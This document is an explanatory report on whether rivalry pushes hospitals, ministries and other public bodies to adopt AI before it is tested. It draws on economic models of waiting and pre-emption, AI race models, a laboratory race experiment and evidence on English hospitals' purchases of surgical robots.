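# Does competitive pressure push public institutions to deploy AI prematurely?

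## What the claim says and what would show it

Public institutions are bodies that governments own, fund or direct to serve the public, such as hospitals, ministries, universities and armed forces. Many now use artificial intelligence (AI) in ordinary work. Doctors use ambient AI tools, which listen to conversations with patients and draft the medical notes. Diplomats at the US State Department have a chatbot that saves staff about two hours a week, according to an official's estimate in Will (2026), *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, analysed a 2024 survey of 2,174 public and private hospitals. They found that 31.5% already used generative AI (software that produces new text or images) inside their patient records, and another 24.7% planned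 to within a year.

One worry is that rivalry drives the spread of AI in public institutions. A hospital or ministry that fears falling behind may start using AI before anyone has checked it properly, and may loosen its safeguards to do so. Safeguards are checks meant to prevent or catch harm, such as testing, certification, human review, monitoring and a right of appeal. Competitive adoption pressure is the push to adopt a technology because rivals or peers have it or soon will, apart from its merits for the adopter.

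Critics also often make the opposite complaint, that public bodies adopt useful tools too slowly and people suffer in the meantime. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025) describes American health systems as notoriously slow to adopt new technology, with ambient AI tools as a striking exception. Both complaints could be true, either of different institutions or of different tools within one institution.

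### What public bodies compete for

A public hospital that charges patients nothing can still have rivals if its income depends on how many patients it treats. In *Population Centered and Patient Focused Purchasing*, Ham describes the "efficiency trap" of the older British arrangement, in which a hospital on a fixed budget lost out by treating extra people because its costs rose and its income did not. The government responded by tying hospitals' funding to the patients they treated.

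How hard a hospital competes depends on the detailed rules it operates under. Bevan and Skellern (2011), in *Does competition between hospitals improve clinical quality?*, compare two periods in the English National Health Service (NHS). From 1991 to 1997, the trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, could not keep a surplus and so had little incentive to win a larger share of patients. In the 2000s, the government fixed prices, let its best-performing trusts keep their surpluses and, from 2006, gave patients a choice of hospital for planned surgery. The King's Fund's *Understanding New Labour's market reforms* (2011) lists competition between NHS and independent hospitals among the reforms' aims. An English public hospital could now lose patients, and the income attached to them, to a private one.

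Rankings can create competitive pressure on public institutions even without a market. The UK government's *Landmark NHS league tables launched to drive up standards* describes the quarterly ranking of every English trust, which ministers began in September 2025. Top trusts gain autonomy and may reinvest surpluses in improvements such as new diagnostic equipment, while managers of persistently failing trusts may lose pay. Trusts are initially sorted into four performance bands by quartile, so a quarter of them start in the lowest band even if all of them improve.

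Institutions also compete for staff. Wyatt Brieser, chief executive of Hammond-Henry Hospital in Illinois, expects AI to make healthcare careers more attractive and so help with recruitment and retention. Universities compete for standing and the money that comes with it. According to *The University AI Didn't Replace* (2026), governments and industry increasingly direct funds to institutions that show leadership in AI-enabled education. But it also describes universities as looking to their peers before any major change, a "cautious imitation" that may slow them down.

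Armed forces compete with those of other states for military advantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that governments increasingly treat AI development as economically and strategically important. This concerns building AI, so separate evidence is needed on whether this view also hurries a ministry into using a particular system.

### Four links

The claim is a chain, and each link can break while the others hold:

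1. Adoption by rivals creates pressure on an institution.
2. The pressure brings its own adoption forward.
3. Earlier adoption comes with weaker safeguards.
4. The result is worse for the public than waiting would have been.

The first link is not obvious, because watching peers can also slow an institution down. *Responsible AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Nikiforova, Lnenicka and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard division of the outside pressures on public bodies: coercive pressure from laws and funding rules, normative pressure from professional standards, and mimetic pressure, the tendency to copy successful-looking peers when unsure what to do. Copying speeds up deployment only once those peers have deployed AI. In interviews for *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, three of 20 professionals said they would be most comfortable using AI once it was common practice.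 One of them, a trainee family doctor who feared mistakes and complaints, would not be comfortable "until everyone was doing it".

Competitive pressure can also fail to change what institutions do. Bevan and Skellern quote an evaluation of the 1990s NHS market that found little measurable change, because "the incentives were too weak and the constraints were too strong". A hospital with no money to spend may feel pressure to match its neighbour's purchase and still buy nothing.

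Evidence from English hospitals on the third link is mixed. Bevan and Skellern report that in the 1990s, when hospitals competed partly on price, stronger competition was associated with shorter waiting times but more deaths after heart attacks. Purchasers could see waiting times but not death rates. After the 2000s reforms, with fixed prices and published information on quality, two studies found fewer deaths where competition was stronger. Neither period concerned AI, and economists still dispute the later findings. But the contrast suggests that competition erodes the aspects of quality that nobody can observe, and most patients cannot observe whether a hospital tested its software. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes a similar view of competition in general. Actors who each behave reasonably can end up with a less safe arrangement overall, but liability, coordination and the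 rewards of reliable systems can change the outcome, so the effect has to be shown in each setting.

Each of the four links needs its own evidence. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026. That is weak oversight in an institution with obvious rivals, but the vacancies alone do not show whether rivalry caused them, or whether it would have been better to deploy any particular system later.

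### Early is not the same as premature

Deployment is premature when waiting for more evidence or better safeguards would have had a higher expected value for the public, given what the institution could have known at the time. Whether the tool later works or fails therefore doesn't settle whether its deployment was premature.

The value of waiting is what an adopter gains by delaying until it knows more. Palmer and Smith (1999), in *Incorporating Option Values Into the Economic Evaluation of Health Care Technologies*, borrowed the idea from finance, where the right to decide later has a price. In their example, a technology costs £4,500 and yields, for ever, either £400 a year (probability 0.4) or £200 a year (probability 0.6). The expected yield is £280 a year, so with future money discounted at 5% a year, buying now has an expected net benefit of 280/0.05 − 4,500 = £1,100. If a year's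 delay would reveal which case holds, the buyer could wait and buy only in the good one, a plan worth 0.4 × (400/0.05 − 4,500)/1.05 = £1,333 today. Waiting is therefore worth £233 more than buying now, even though buying now looked worthwhile.

The result depends on the buyer being unable to recover the money once it is spent. If the buyer could resell the equipment at full price after a disappointing first year, buying at once would be worth about £1,386 and would be the right choice. If reselling lost the buyer more than about £92, waiting would again be better.

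Rivalry adds a term to this sum. Suppose a hospital counts costs and benefits as the public does, but also expects to lose £300 of income to a neighbouring hospital while it waits. If the patients who leave get equally good care there, the public loses nothing by the delay. But the hospital would lose more than the £233 it would gain by waiting, so it buys now. Economists call this motive business stealing, which means winning users from a rival instead of serving people who would otherwise have gone unserved. The pressure does damage only if the expected loss exceeds the value of waiting, so a hospital that expected to lose only £200 would wait.

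That value can be large. Palmer and Smith also consider a case where estimated benefits drift up and down at random, with a standard deviation of 10% a year. Immediate adoption then beats waiting only if benefits exceed costs by at least 37%. Under this rule, a health service that normally pays up to £20,000 for a year of life in full health should adopt a technology at once only if it costs £14,600 or less for each such year.

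A hospital can switch software off, and the Peterson Health Technology Institute judges the cost of switching between ambient AI tools to be low, which weakens the case for delay. But Palmer and Smith point out that a programme with small set-up costs can become impossible to withdraw once people have come to expect it.

Waiting does not by itself produce evidence. *Expected value of information and decision making in HTA* (2007), where HTA stands for health technology assessment, considers a new treatment that looks beneficial on uncertain evidence, when no more evidence will arrive unless someone produces it. The options are to adopt without further study, to adopt and run a trial, or to delay and run a trial. They do not include delay without a trial, which would deprive patients of the likely benefit and leave the decision no better informed a year later. *The option value of delay in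 health technology assessment* (2008) notes that earlier methods for valuing delay treated the available information as fixed.

An institution that adopts an AI tool early may check it more carefully than one that adopts it late. For example, one hospital might buy a tool for spotting strokes on brain scans in the first year it is sold. It tests the tool on its own past scans, keeps a radiologist reading every new one, and sets in advance the error rate at which it will stop using the tool. A second hospital waits four years, then buys the same tool because every neighbouring hospital has it, and starts using it without a local test. The second hospital's deployment is still premature if its patients or scanners differ from those in the published trials.

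Real hospitals vary in a similar way. Everson and colleagues asked which hospitals using predictive models (software that estimates, say, a patient's risk of falling) had tested most of those models locally for accuracy and for bias and monitored them afterwards. Of the hospitals that did all three, 40.2% were already using generative AI. Of those that did none, 28.2% were already using it and 52.3% had no plans to do so in the coming year. These figures are enough to rule out simply equating early adoption with carelessness, but they describe a hospital's habits with older tools, so they cannot show how well it checked generative AI.

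### Other reasons to hurry

Haste has many causes, and at least six compete with competition as an explanation.

Staff cuts are one pressure other than competition that can weaken human oversight of AI. Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a person in the loop had become "untenable" because the agency no longer had the resources. Will reports that Rojas would still insist on continuous monitoring and minimal privileges for the software. Rojas mentioned China and Russia, but as a reason to regulate AI.

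Savings targets can have the same effect even if nobody loses a job. In the formal model of *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026), governments under pressure to cut costs or delays hand more administration to AI, even without a rival agency. If safeguards stay the same, protection falls behind even though no one has weakened them.

Institutions may also deploy AI because they are ordered to. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) includes the instruction that agencies "must adopt a forward-leaning and pro-innovation approach". *From Vision to Validation* (2025) links clear central directives and generous budgets to faster adoption in the Gulf states, but it relies on reports from IT and AI professionals, who may be too optimistic. Orders are the hardest of the six to separate from rivalry, because a minister who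 fears falling behind another country can order a hospital to deploy AI even if the hospital itself isn't worried about rivals.

Vendors' offers have a good deal of influence on whether hospitals adopt AI. The Peterson Health Technology Institute found that one company, Commure, gave its ambient AI tool free to customers of its billing software. In the survey that Everson and colleagues analysed, 48.8% of hospitals using Epic, the largest American supplier of patient record systems, already used generative AI, compared with 15.6% of those using Oracle's system. Two neighbouring hospitals may adopt AI in the same month because they share a supplier, and an outsider will see this as imitation.

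Clinicians attribute AI use to workload. Twelve of the 20 professionals in the interview study named pressure on the health system as one reason for using AI, and the Peterson institute identifies burnout as the main reason for buying ambient AI tools.

Finally, people may believe that the AI tools work. Health system leaders told the institute that they considered the risks of these tools manageable. One said that the doctors were "immensely happy" and that the figures on financial return could come later. This is adoption before the evidence is in, without any apparent pressure from a competitor.

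An institution can have several of these motives at once, and it will usually cite the most flattering one in a press release. To isolate the effect of competition, we would need to know whether the same institution would have adopted the same tool, on the same date and with the same checks, if none of its peers had it. The nearest practical substitute is to compare institutions that have similar budgets, suppliers, workloads and orders from above but face different numbers of rivals.

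### What each kind of evidence can establish

Formal models and laboratory experiments can identify assumptions under which rivalry causes hasty adoption, but they cannot show how often real institutions meet those assumptions.

Studies of how medical technologies spread, such as those on surgical robots, track real purchases and provide evidence mainly about the second link. A persistent problem for them is reverse causation. In Bevan and Skellern's example, a good hospital draws patients from far away, so its quality makes it appear to have more competitors. Researchers get around this by studying changes that hospitals did not choose, such as a new law on patient choice. Even then, what managers actually do in response to a rival remains a "black box", a phrase Bevan and Skellern take from the economist Carol Propper.

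Surveys of hospital AI count who uses a tool and who has tested it, but a survey taken at one moment cannot show whether pressure came before adoption. Official directives show the reasons leaders publicly endorse, but they are weak evidence of what happened afterwards on a ward or in a benefits office. Of these sources, only case reports can follow one decision from motive to harm. But investigators and journalists pick cases because something went wrong, so the reports are little help in estimating how common such cases are. Measures of adoption speed show which institutions move fast or slowly. Judging whether a speed is too fast or too slow also requires an estimate of what waiting would have been worth, which few institutions have made.

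## Models and experiments on adopting under rivalry

### Two hospitals and an untested tool

Rivalry can lead two well-run hospitals to adopt a tool that both would have been better off testing first. Suppose a company offers software to two public hospitals in the same city. The software warns staff when a patient is about to get worse, and it is equally likely to be good or bad. A good tool is worth +10 to a hospital and its patients. A bad one is worth −12, because staff chase false alarms and miss real ones. Adopting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 12 = −1 on average.

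The hospital can instead test the tool on its own patients and adopt it only if it works. If the tool is good, the delay reduces the benefit by 2, because patients go without it in the meantime. If it is bad, the hospital never uses it and loses nothing. Waiting is worth 0.5 × (10 − 2) = +4, which is 5 more than adopting now, so a hospital with no rival should wait.

Now suppose patients notice which hospital has the new tool. If one hospital adopts at once while the other is still testing, some of the waiting hospital's patients switch to its rival, and their funding moves with them. Let s be what the waiting hospital loses and its rival gains.

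- If the rival waits, waiting is worth 4 and adopting now is worth −1 + s.
- If the rival adopts now, waiting is worth 4 − s and adopting now is worth −1.

In both cases, adopting now is better once s exceeds 5. The table gives the results for s = 6, with the hospital's own result first and its rival's second.

| | Rival waits | Rival adopts now |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital waits | 4, 4 | −2, 5 |
| Hospital adopts now | 5, −2 | −1, −1 |

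Each hospital does better by adopting now, whatever the other does, so both adopt. Neither gains any patients, and both get −1, when they would have got 4 each if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen without anyone being foolish or misinformed, since both managers know the odds and would prefer that everyone waited.

A hospital that waits alone gets −2, so one hospital's good intentions don't solve the problem. A rule that stops both hospitals from using the tool untested gives each of them 4. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds a similar gap in a model of companies building the most advanced AI. Three racing companies get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months. A common rule would stretch that period to 69 months, while restraint by one company achieves much less.

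The harm rivalry does depends on the probability p that the tool is good. Adopting now is worth 22p − 12 and waiting is worth 8p, so waiting is better by 12 − 14p. At p = 0.8, a small amount of rivalry is enough to make both hospitals rush, but each loses only 0.8 by it. Above about p = 0.86, adopting at once is better even without rivalry. So rivalry most easily speeds up the adoption of tools that probably work, and rushing those does the public the least harm. Rivalry does serious damage only if it is strong or if something else also pushes the hospitals to adopt early.

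### Changing the assumptions

Weak liability is one such push. In the example, the hospital bears all the harm from a bad tool. If patients instead bear half of it without compensation, the hospital loses only 6 from a bad tool. Adopting now is then worth +2 to the hospital, and it rushes once s exceeds 2. A hospital that bears less than 2 of the 12 will adopt the tool untested even with no rival. Liability can also discourage early adoption. If a hospital must pay a penalty of 4, on top of the full harm, whenever an untested tool turns out bad, the threshold rises from 5 to 7 and both hospitals wait at s = 6.

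*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) also proposes liability to slow a race, but the race is to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all human intellectual work). In Tan's model, a failure ruins everyone, including a rival who held back. Because waiting gives no protection, even the risk of a huge catastrophe doesn't slow the race. Most public services are different, since a hospital that waits, for example, spares its own patients the harm of a bad tool.

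Sharing test results can reduce the losses from waiting. Suppose a national body publishes results that let each hospital finish its own test in half the time. The loss from delay then falls from 2 to 1, so waiting is worth 4.5. A hospital that waits while its rival adopts also loses patients for only half as long, so that loss falls from 6 to 3. Adopting while the rival waits is now worth −1 + 3 = 2, which is less than the 4.5 from waiting. The threshold for s rises from 5 to 11.

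But if the only way to learn about a tool is to watch somebody else use it, everyone may wait. Suppose neither hospital can run its own test and no patients move. The hospital that adopts first gets −1 on average, and the one that watches gets 4. If neither adopts, both get 0 indefinitely. Each prefers to watch, so the city gets nothing, although one early adopter would have brought it 3 in total. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002), a survey of economic models and evidence, describes several versions of this waiting game. In one of them, by Mariotti, firms may never adopt a useful technology.

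Rivalry can also delay adoption when the gains shrink with each new adopter. A safer tool might be worth +10 if good and only −1.5 if bad. A hospital with no rival should adopt it at once, because adopting now is worth 4.25 and waiting is worth 4. But if the gain comes from treating people who previously went without care, two hospitals with the tool would have to share those patients. Once its rival has adopted, a hospital can expect only 5 from a good tool, and delay reduces that by only 1. Adopting now is then worth 1.75 and waiting is worth 2, so it waits. Hoppe makes the same point about firms. A firm with a competitor forgoes less profit by waiting than a monopolist does, so it may wait when the monopolist would adopt.

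Some public bodies, such as a country's only tax office, cannot lose users, so s = 0. In the original example, that office should test the tool and collect its 4. Its managers may still hurry because a minister wants results, or wait too long because they fear blame if something goes wrong. If they care about their standing among tax offices abroad, s is no longer zero, but it now measures prestige, which is hard for an outsider to count, unlike funding.

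### Theories of waiting and racing

The idea that waiting has value comes from the economics of investment under uncertainty, which Dixit and Pindyck set out in their 1994 book of that name. Hoppe describes Jensen's early application of this idea to technology, in which a firm receives a stream of good and bad signals about an innovation. The firm revises its estimate after each signal and adopts once its confidence passes a threshold.

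A firm that is better at gathering information sets that threshold higher and tends to adopt later. Hoppe cites Weiss's study of circuit board manufacturers, in which firms with more skill and knowledge were less inclined to adopt early. Everson and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their survey of American hospitals, where those that tested older tools more carefully were ahead in adopting generative AI.

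AI tools keep improving, which complicates the decision to adopt them. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a firm that can deploy an AI system now, wait, or run a pilot that teaches it how to use AI without committing it to a full system. A system bought today captures only part of later improvements. Suppose the firm would learn nothing from deploying early and, if it waits, has an 80% chance of wanting to deploy later. Faster expected progress then favours waiting if today's system would capture less than 80% of the improvement. Tewari's main model leaves out competition, but the hospital example can include a pilot.

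Suppose a pilot costs 1 but otherwise works like the test, so it is worth 3, and patients find a pilot half as attractive as full adoption. With s = 6, a piloting hospital takes patients worth 3 from a rival that waits and loses patients worth 3 to a rival that adopts. The pilot is therefore worth 6 against a rival that waits, 3 against one that also pilots and 0 against one that adopts. In each case piloting beats both waiting and adopting, so both hospitals run pilots and get 3 each instead of −1. This result holds only if the pilot is a real test that the hospital is prepared to act on, and if patients or funders give the hospital some credit for running it.

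Pre-emption means adopting early to stop a rival from adopting first. In Reinganum's *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981), two firms choose when to adopt an innovation that cuts their costs. The first to adopt profits at the other's expense, but waiting makes adoption cheaper. If each firm must fix its date in advance, the two adopt at different times and the first earns more.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, let the firms react to each other instead. If June is the best month to go first and one firm plans to adopt then, the other will plan for May, so the first moves to April, and so on. They stop only when going first is so early and expensive that it is no better than going second. But if going first gains little, both firms can settle on adopting late, much as both hospitals wait when s is below 5.

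Hoppe models pre-emption when firms are unsure whether an innovation works. If it very probably works, the firms race to adopt it. Below a certain probability, each prefers to let the other adopt first and learn from the result. A small drop in the odds can turn a race into a waiting game, which can leave both firms better off. Evidence from real firms is limited. Hoppe cites Genesove's finding that American newspapers were less likely to adopt a new kind of printing press after their only local competitor had closed, which fits pre-emption. But a study of computer-controlled machine tools in Britain found little sign that firms' timing depended on their rivals. Hoppe also reports Riordan's theoretical result that regulating prices and market entry may slow adoption by making pre-emption less rewarding. Governments often regulate both for public hospitals, so the pressure to adopt early may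 be weaker there than among private firms.

Unlike these models of timing, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes a choice about how much safety to give up, and centres on it. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each picks a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding a disaster if it wins. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Enmity, e, runs from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

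Suppose none of the n teams knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth the enmity e times its safety level. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1. If μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity lowers these figures to zero and 60%.

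Surprisingly, if the two teams in the 50% case learn how capable they both are, the chance of disaster rises to 67%, because a team that knows the race is close has more reason to cut corners. A hospital learns about a tool from test results and about its rivals from a league table, and these two kinds of information may have opposite effects on haste. Armstrong and colleagues' percentages don't apply to hospitals, though, because their race has only one winner, while a hospital that adopts a good tool second still has a good tool.

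### Copying without competing

Institutions can also copy each other when they aren't competing. In 1992 the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described information cascades, in which people sensibly ignore their own evidence because of what others have done. Suppose hospitals decide in turn whether to adopt a tool that is equally likely to be good or bad, and that each would gain as much from a good tool as it would lose from a bad one. Each hospital runs a private check that gives the right answer two times in three. It can see what earlier hospitals decided, but not their results.

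If the first two hospitals adopt a tool, the third should adopt it too, even if its own check of the tool came out badly. The two adoptions imply two good results, which outweigh its one bad result. The same reasoning applies to every later hospital. If hospitals follow their own checks when the evidence is evenly balanced, a bad tool will set off such a run of adoptions one time in five. An observer then learns no more from the hundredth adoption than from the second. If the hospitals published their results along with their decisions, later ones would soon discover the mistake.

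Sociologists have a different account. DiMaggio and Powell's *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) introduced the division of outside pressures into coercive, normative and mimetic to explain why organisations in the same field become so alike. They argued that this can happen without making the organisations more efficient. They expected more copying where goals are unclear, and public bodies often have vague goals and few clear measures of success. Copying a famous hospital's purchase also gives a manager an easy way to justify it later.

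All three mechanisms look the same from outside, because in each case one institution adopts a tool and others soon follow. They differ in who follows whom and in what would stop them. If hospitals are competing for patients, they should react most to neighbours that treat the same people. A hospital that copies a famous one on another continent is unlikely to be competing for its patients. Good public evidence against a tool should end a cascade quickly, but it may not end a race if patients never hear of the evidence, or copying if the tool has become a mark of a modern hospital.

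### Pressure without a rival

Governments can also face pressure to adopt AI when they have no rival and nobody to copy. Peterson's *AI Governance under Political Turnover* describes this situation with a three-stage formal model.

Laws, staffing and agency design set the safeguards at the start. These safeguards limit how many times insiders can try to get an action approved, separate the people who evaluate actions from those who carry them out, and let outsiders challenge decisions and get them reversed.

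The government then comes under pressure to modernise. It chooses how much of its work to put through AI, which Peterson calls scale. It also chooses how far to turn its review of that work into fixed, repeatable rules, which Peterson calls codification. Scale requires codification because staff can examine only so many unclear cases by hand.

Finally, a new government inherits the system, and there is some chance that it is autocratic. An autocratic government can break the rules openly, or it can try different versions of an abusive action until one passes review. Codification makes open violations easier to detect, but it also makes this trial and error easier. In the main version of the model, trial and error succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−m), where m is a baseline vulnerability plus the product of scale, codification and a factor that shrinks as safeguards get stronger.

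In an invented example, the baseline is 0, the safeguard factor is 1, and scale and codification are both 0.3. Then m is 0.09 and the probability of successful abuse is about 9%. If the government doubles both scale and codification, m rises to 0.36 and the probability to about 30%, even with the safeguards unchanged. Peterson's Proposition 3 holds more generally that stronger pressure leads the government to choose a larger scale, and the codification that comes with it. If safeguards stay fixed, enough pressure can push the risk of abuse past any level one considers dangerous.

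The pressure in this model is a demand for lower costs, shorter delays and more consistent decisions. Fear of another country could add to this pressure, but the model has no second government to respond, so it contains no race like the one between the two hospitals.

Higher risk alone does not make a deployment premature. The government in Peterson's model already considers the danger of abuse in choosing how much AI to use, and the extra capacity may outweigh that danger. The case for waiting is stronger if the pressure is temporary. Peterson argues that later governments may only partly undo what an earlier one built in a hurry, because rebuilding is expensive. As in Dixit and Pindyck's theory, there is more reason to delay a decision that is hard to reverse.

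### Races in the laboratory

Experiments can test whether real people rush when theory predicts they will. In *Preemption Games*, Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2010) gave players an investment opportunity whose value moved up and down at random. The first to invest took everything. Competition drastically lowered the value at which people invested, as the theory had predicted. The working-paper version describes 72 participants, matched at random into 600 groups of three. The experiment is good evidence that rivals make people move sooner. But the players who rushed gave up only their own money, and nobody had to choose between speed and safety.

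Fernández Domingos and Han added that choice in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). They adapted a model from *To regulate or not* (2019), in which developing a technology safely costs more and takes longer. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company racing against one other company.

In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Players earned 1 unit each for the round if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the one who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

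Choosing Unsafe also carried a risk, because a winner who had done so could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that Fernández Domingos and Han set at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The race lasts nine rounds on average. Two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 units each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 61 units each at the lowest maximum risk, 27 at the middle one and 7 at the highest. In the two riskier groups, as in the hospital example, both players do badly if both rush. But the temptation to choose Unsafe is strong, because a lead of half a step wins the whole prize. Even at the highest risk, a player who chooses Unsafe just once in nine rounds can expect about 99 units against a rival who never does. League tables that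 sort hospitals into bands can create a milder version of this temptation, since a small improvement may move a hospital into a higher band.

From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The 10% group chose Unsafe somewhat more often, but the researchers added that group later, and about two-thirds of its participants came from South Africa, compared with under a quarter of the 60% group. The gap was no longer statistically significant in analyses that adjusted for nationality and other differences.

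The more interesting results come from unplanned analyses. Players' odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if their opponent had just chosen it. This fits the idea that one competitor's shortcuts encourage another's.

The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being a step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After players had chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimate was reversed, and those in front were more inclined to choose it again. The effect of position is also hard to separate from that of past behaviour, because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe.

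Fernández Domingos and Han gave every participant a rival and varied the risk but not the competition, so they could not measure how much of the Unsafe play the competition caused. Some participants may have played Unsafe simply because it paid more each round. The lack of a group without rivals is the most important limitation for judging whether rivalry makes institutions careless. The harm also fell on the players themselves, whereas a hospital's mistakes fall largely on its patients. A more relevant experiment would compare people with and without a rival, have a third party suffer the harm, and offer the option of testing first.

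### Simulated organisations

In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 firms for 300 days, using a language model to make each firm's decisions about adopting AI. They ran the same economy three times with insurance against losses from AI failures and three times without it. By the end, 84.4% of firms had adopted AI in the runs with insurance, compared with 75.0% in the runs without it. An average of 1.3 firms went bankrupt with insurance and 4.3 without.

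The great advantage of this method is that the same firms can face the same accidents twice with only one rule changed, which is impossible in real life. A simulation of hospitals could remove every rival and leave budgets, suppliers and workloads unchanged. It could also reveal unnoticed consequences of a set of assumptions, and so suggest what to look for in real data.

But Yuan and colleagues gave their firms different degrees of sensitivity to their peers' choices and drew on the theory of information cascades when they designed the firms' behaviour, so if these firms copy each other, that is no evidence that real ones do. One of the checks on the simulation confirmed that firms considered only three of the four AI suppliers at a time, which is the limit set in the program. A language model's training data may also contain a great deal about herd behaviour, and the model may reproduce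 it as typical of firms.

Studies can also leave out important effects. For example, insurance might make firms more careless with AI, since someone else pays for the damage. Yuan and colleagues held this effect constant, so their results can't show whether the extra adoption came with weaker safeguards.

Simpler simulations have the same limits. Fernández Domingos and Han built one in which players with fixed strategies copy those who earn more. It roughly reproduced their participants' choices, but it fitted best when the simulated players often tried strategies at random and had only a weak preference for copying higher earners. The simulation shows that copying and retaliation could have produced the behaviour in the experiment. Other explanations might fit just as well, and only observations of real institutions can show which explanation applies to a hospital or a ministry.

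## How competition affected hospitals' purchases of robots and scanners

Economists have long suspected that hospitals competing for patients and doctors buy more equipment than medical need justifies, a hypothesis they call the medical arms race. Researchers can check it against records of what hospitals bought. The findings may not fully carry over to AI, because equipment costs more than most software and is harder to abandon.

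### Robots in English prostate surgery

English hospitals compete for men with prostate cancer through the care they offer, because the NHS fixes prices and patients can choose their hospital. Some hospitals remove the prostate with a surgical robot. The surgeon sits at a console and steers the robot's fine instruments through small cuts. The alternatives are open surgery, which needs a larger cut, and ordinary keyhole surgery, in which the surgeon moves the instruments by hand.

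*Effect of patient choice and hospital competition on service configuration and technology* (Aggarwal, Lewis and colleagues, 2017) tracked 19,256 men who had their prostates removed at 65 NHS centres between 2010 and 2014. About one in three did not use their nearest centre. Health economists usually estimate that hospitals have a reason to improve if 5–10% of patients go elsewhere.

For each centre, Aggarwal and colleagues compared the number of men who came from other centres' areas with the number of local men who went elsewhere. Twenty-three centres gained patients, 37 lost them and five showed no clear difference. Of the 12 centres that already used robots routinely at the start of 2010, ten gained patients over the next five years and two lost them.

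Of the 37 centres that lost patients, ten had closed their prostate surgery service by the end of 2014. No centre with a robot closed its service, however many patients it lost. Meanwhile, most of the remaining centres acquired robots.

| | Centres with robots | All centres | Share with robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2010 | 12 | 65 | 18% |
| End of 2014 | 39 | 55 | 71% |
| 2017 | 42 | 49 | 86% |

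In October 2015, NHS England published guidance recommending that hospitals introduce robotic prostate surgery in phases. By then most centres already offered it.

Aggarwal and colleagues used an index to measure how much competition each centre faced. For every patient who lived within an hour's drive of the centre, they counted the centres, k, within an hour's drive of that patient. The index is 1 minus the average of 1/k. If a centre's patients can reach no other centre, k is always 1 and the index is 0. If half of them can reach two centres and half can reach four, the average of 1/2 and 1/4 is 0.375, so the index is 0.625. The most competitive quarter of centres scored between 0.87 and 0.92, roughly what they would score if every patient could reach eight to twelve centres.

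Seven of the 17 centres in that top quarter had robots at the start of 2010, compared with five of the other 48. Six of the 17 closed, compared with four of the 48. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals bought robots to avoid losing patients to centres that already had them. A hospital that lost enough patients could lose the whole service as well as income, because national policy required each centre to do a minimum number of operations a year.

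The evidence that hospitals faced competitive pressure is clearer than the evidence of how they responded to it. Early robots were more common in areas that the index classed as competitive, but these are mostly cities, and city hospitals differ from others in many ways. Aggarwal and colleagues do not report whether, among the 53 centres that started without a robot, those under more pressure bought one sooner. A hospital that expected to close its service was also unlikely to buy an expensive machine for it, which may partly explain why no robotic centre closed.

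In *The diffusion of robotic surgery*, Maynou Pujolras, Pearson and McGuire (2022) followed 173 English hospitals from 2000 to 2018 and found other influences on robot purchases. Hospitals with more urologists, and those serving wealthier areas, were more likely to adopt a robot. A large department can spread the cost over more operations, whether or not the hospital has a rival.

### Early or premature?

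Hospitals bought most of these robots before there was good evidence that they were better for patients. *Technology Adoption and Market Allocation* (Horn, Sacarny and Zhou, 2021) reports that only one randomised trial had directly compared robotic with open prostate surgery by 2021. That trial, published in 2016, detected no benefit from the robot. Reviews of trials had also found similar outcomes for open, keyhole and robotic operations. A 2023 review, *Robotic Surgery in Urology*, was enthusiastic about the technology but stated that its place in everyday practice would depend on trials showing significant clinical advantages.

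The clearest cost of the robots was money, since a trial that detects no benefit does not show that they harm anyone. Horn and colleagues put the price of a robot at about $2 million and the cost of each operation at 13% more than keyhole surgery. Equipping 30 more English centres at that price would cost at least $60 million before maintenance, which the NHS could have spent on other patients.

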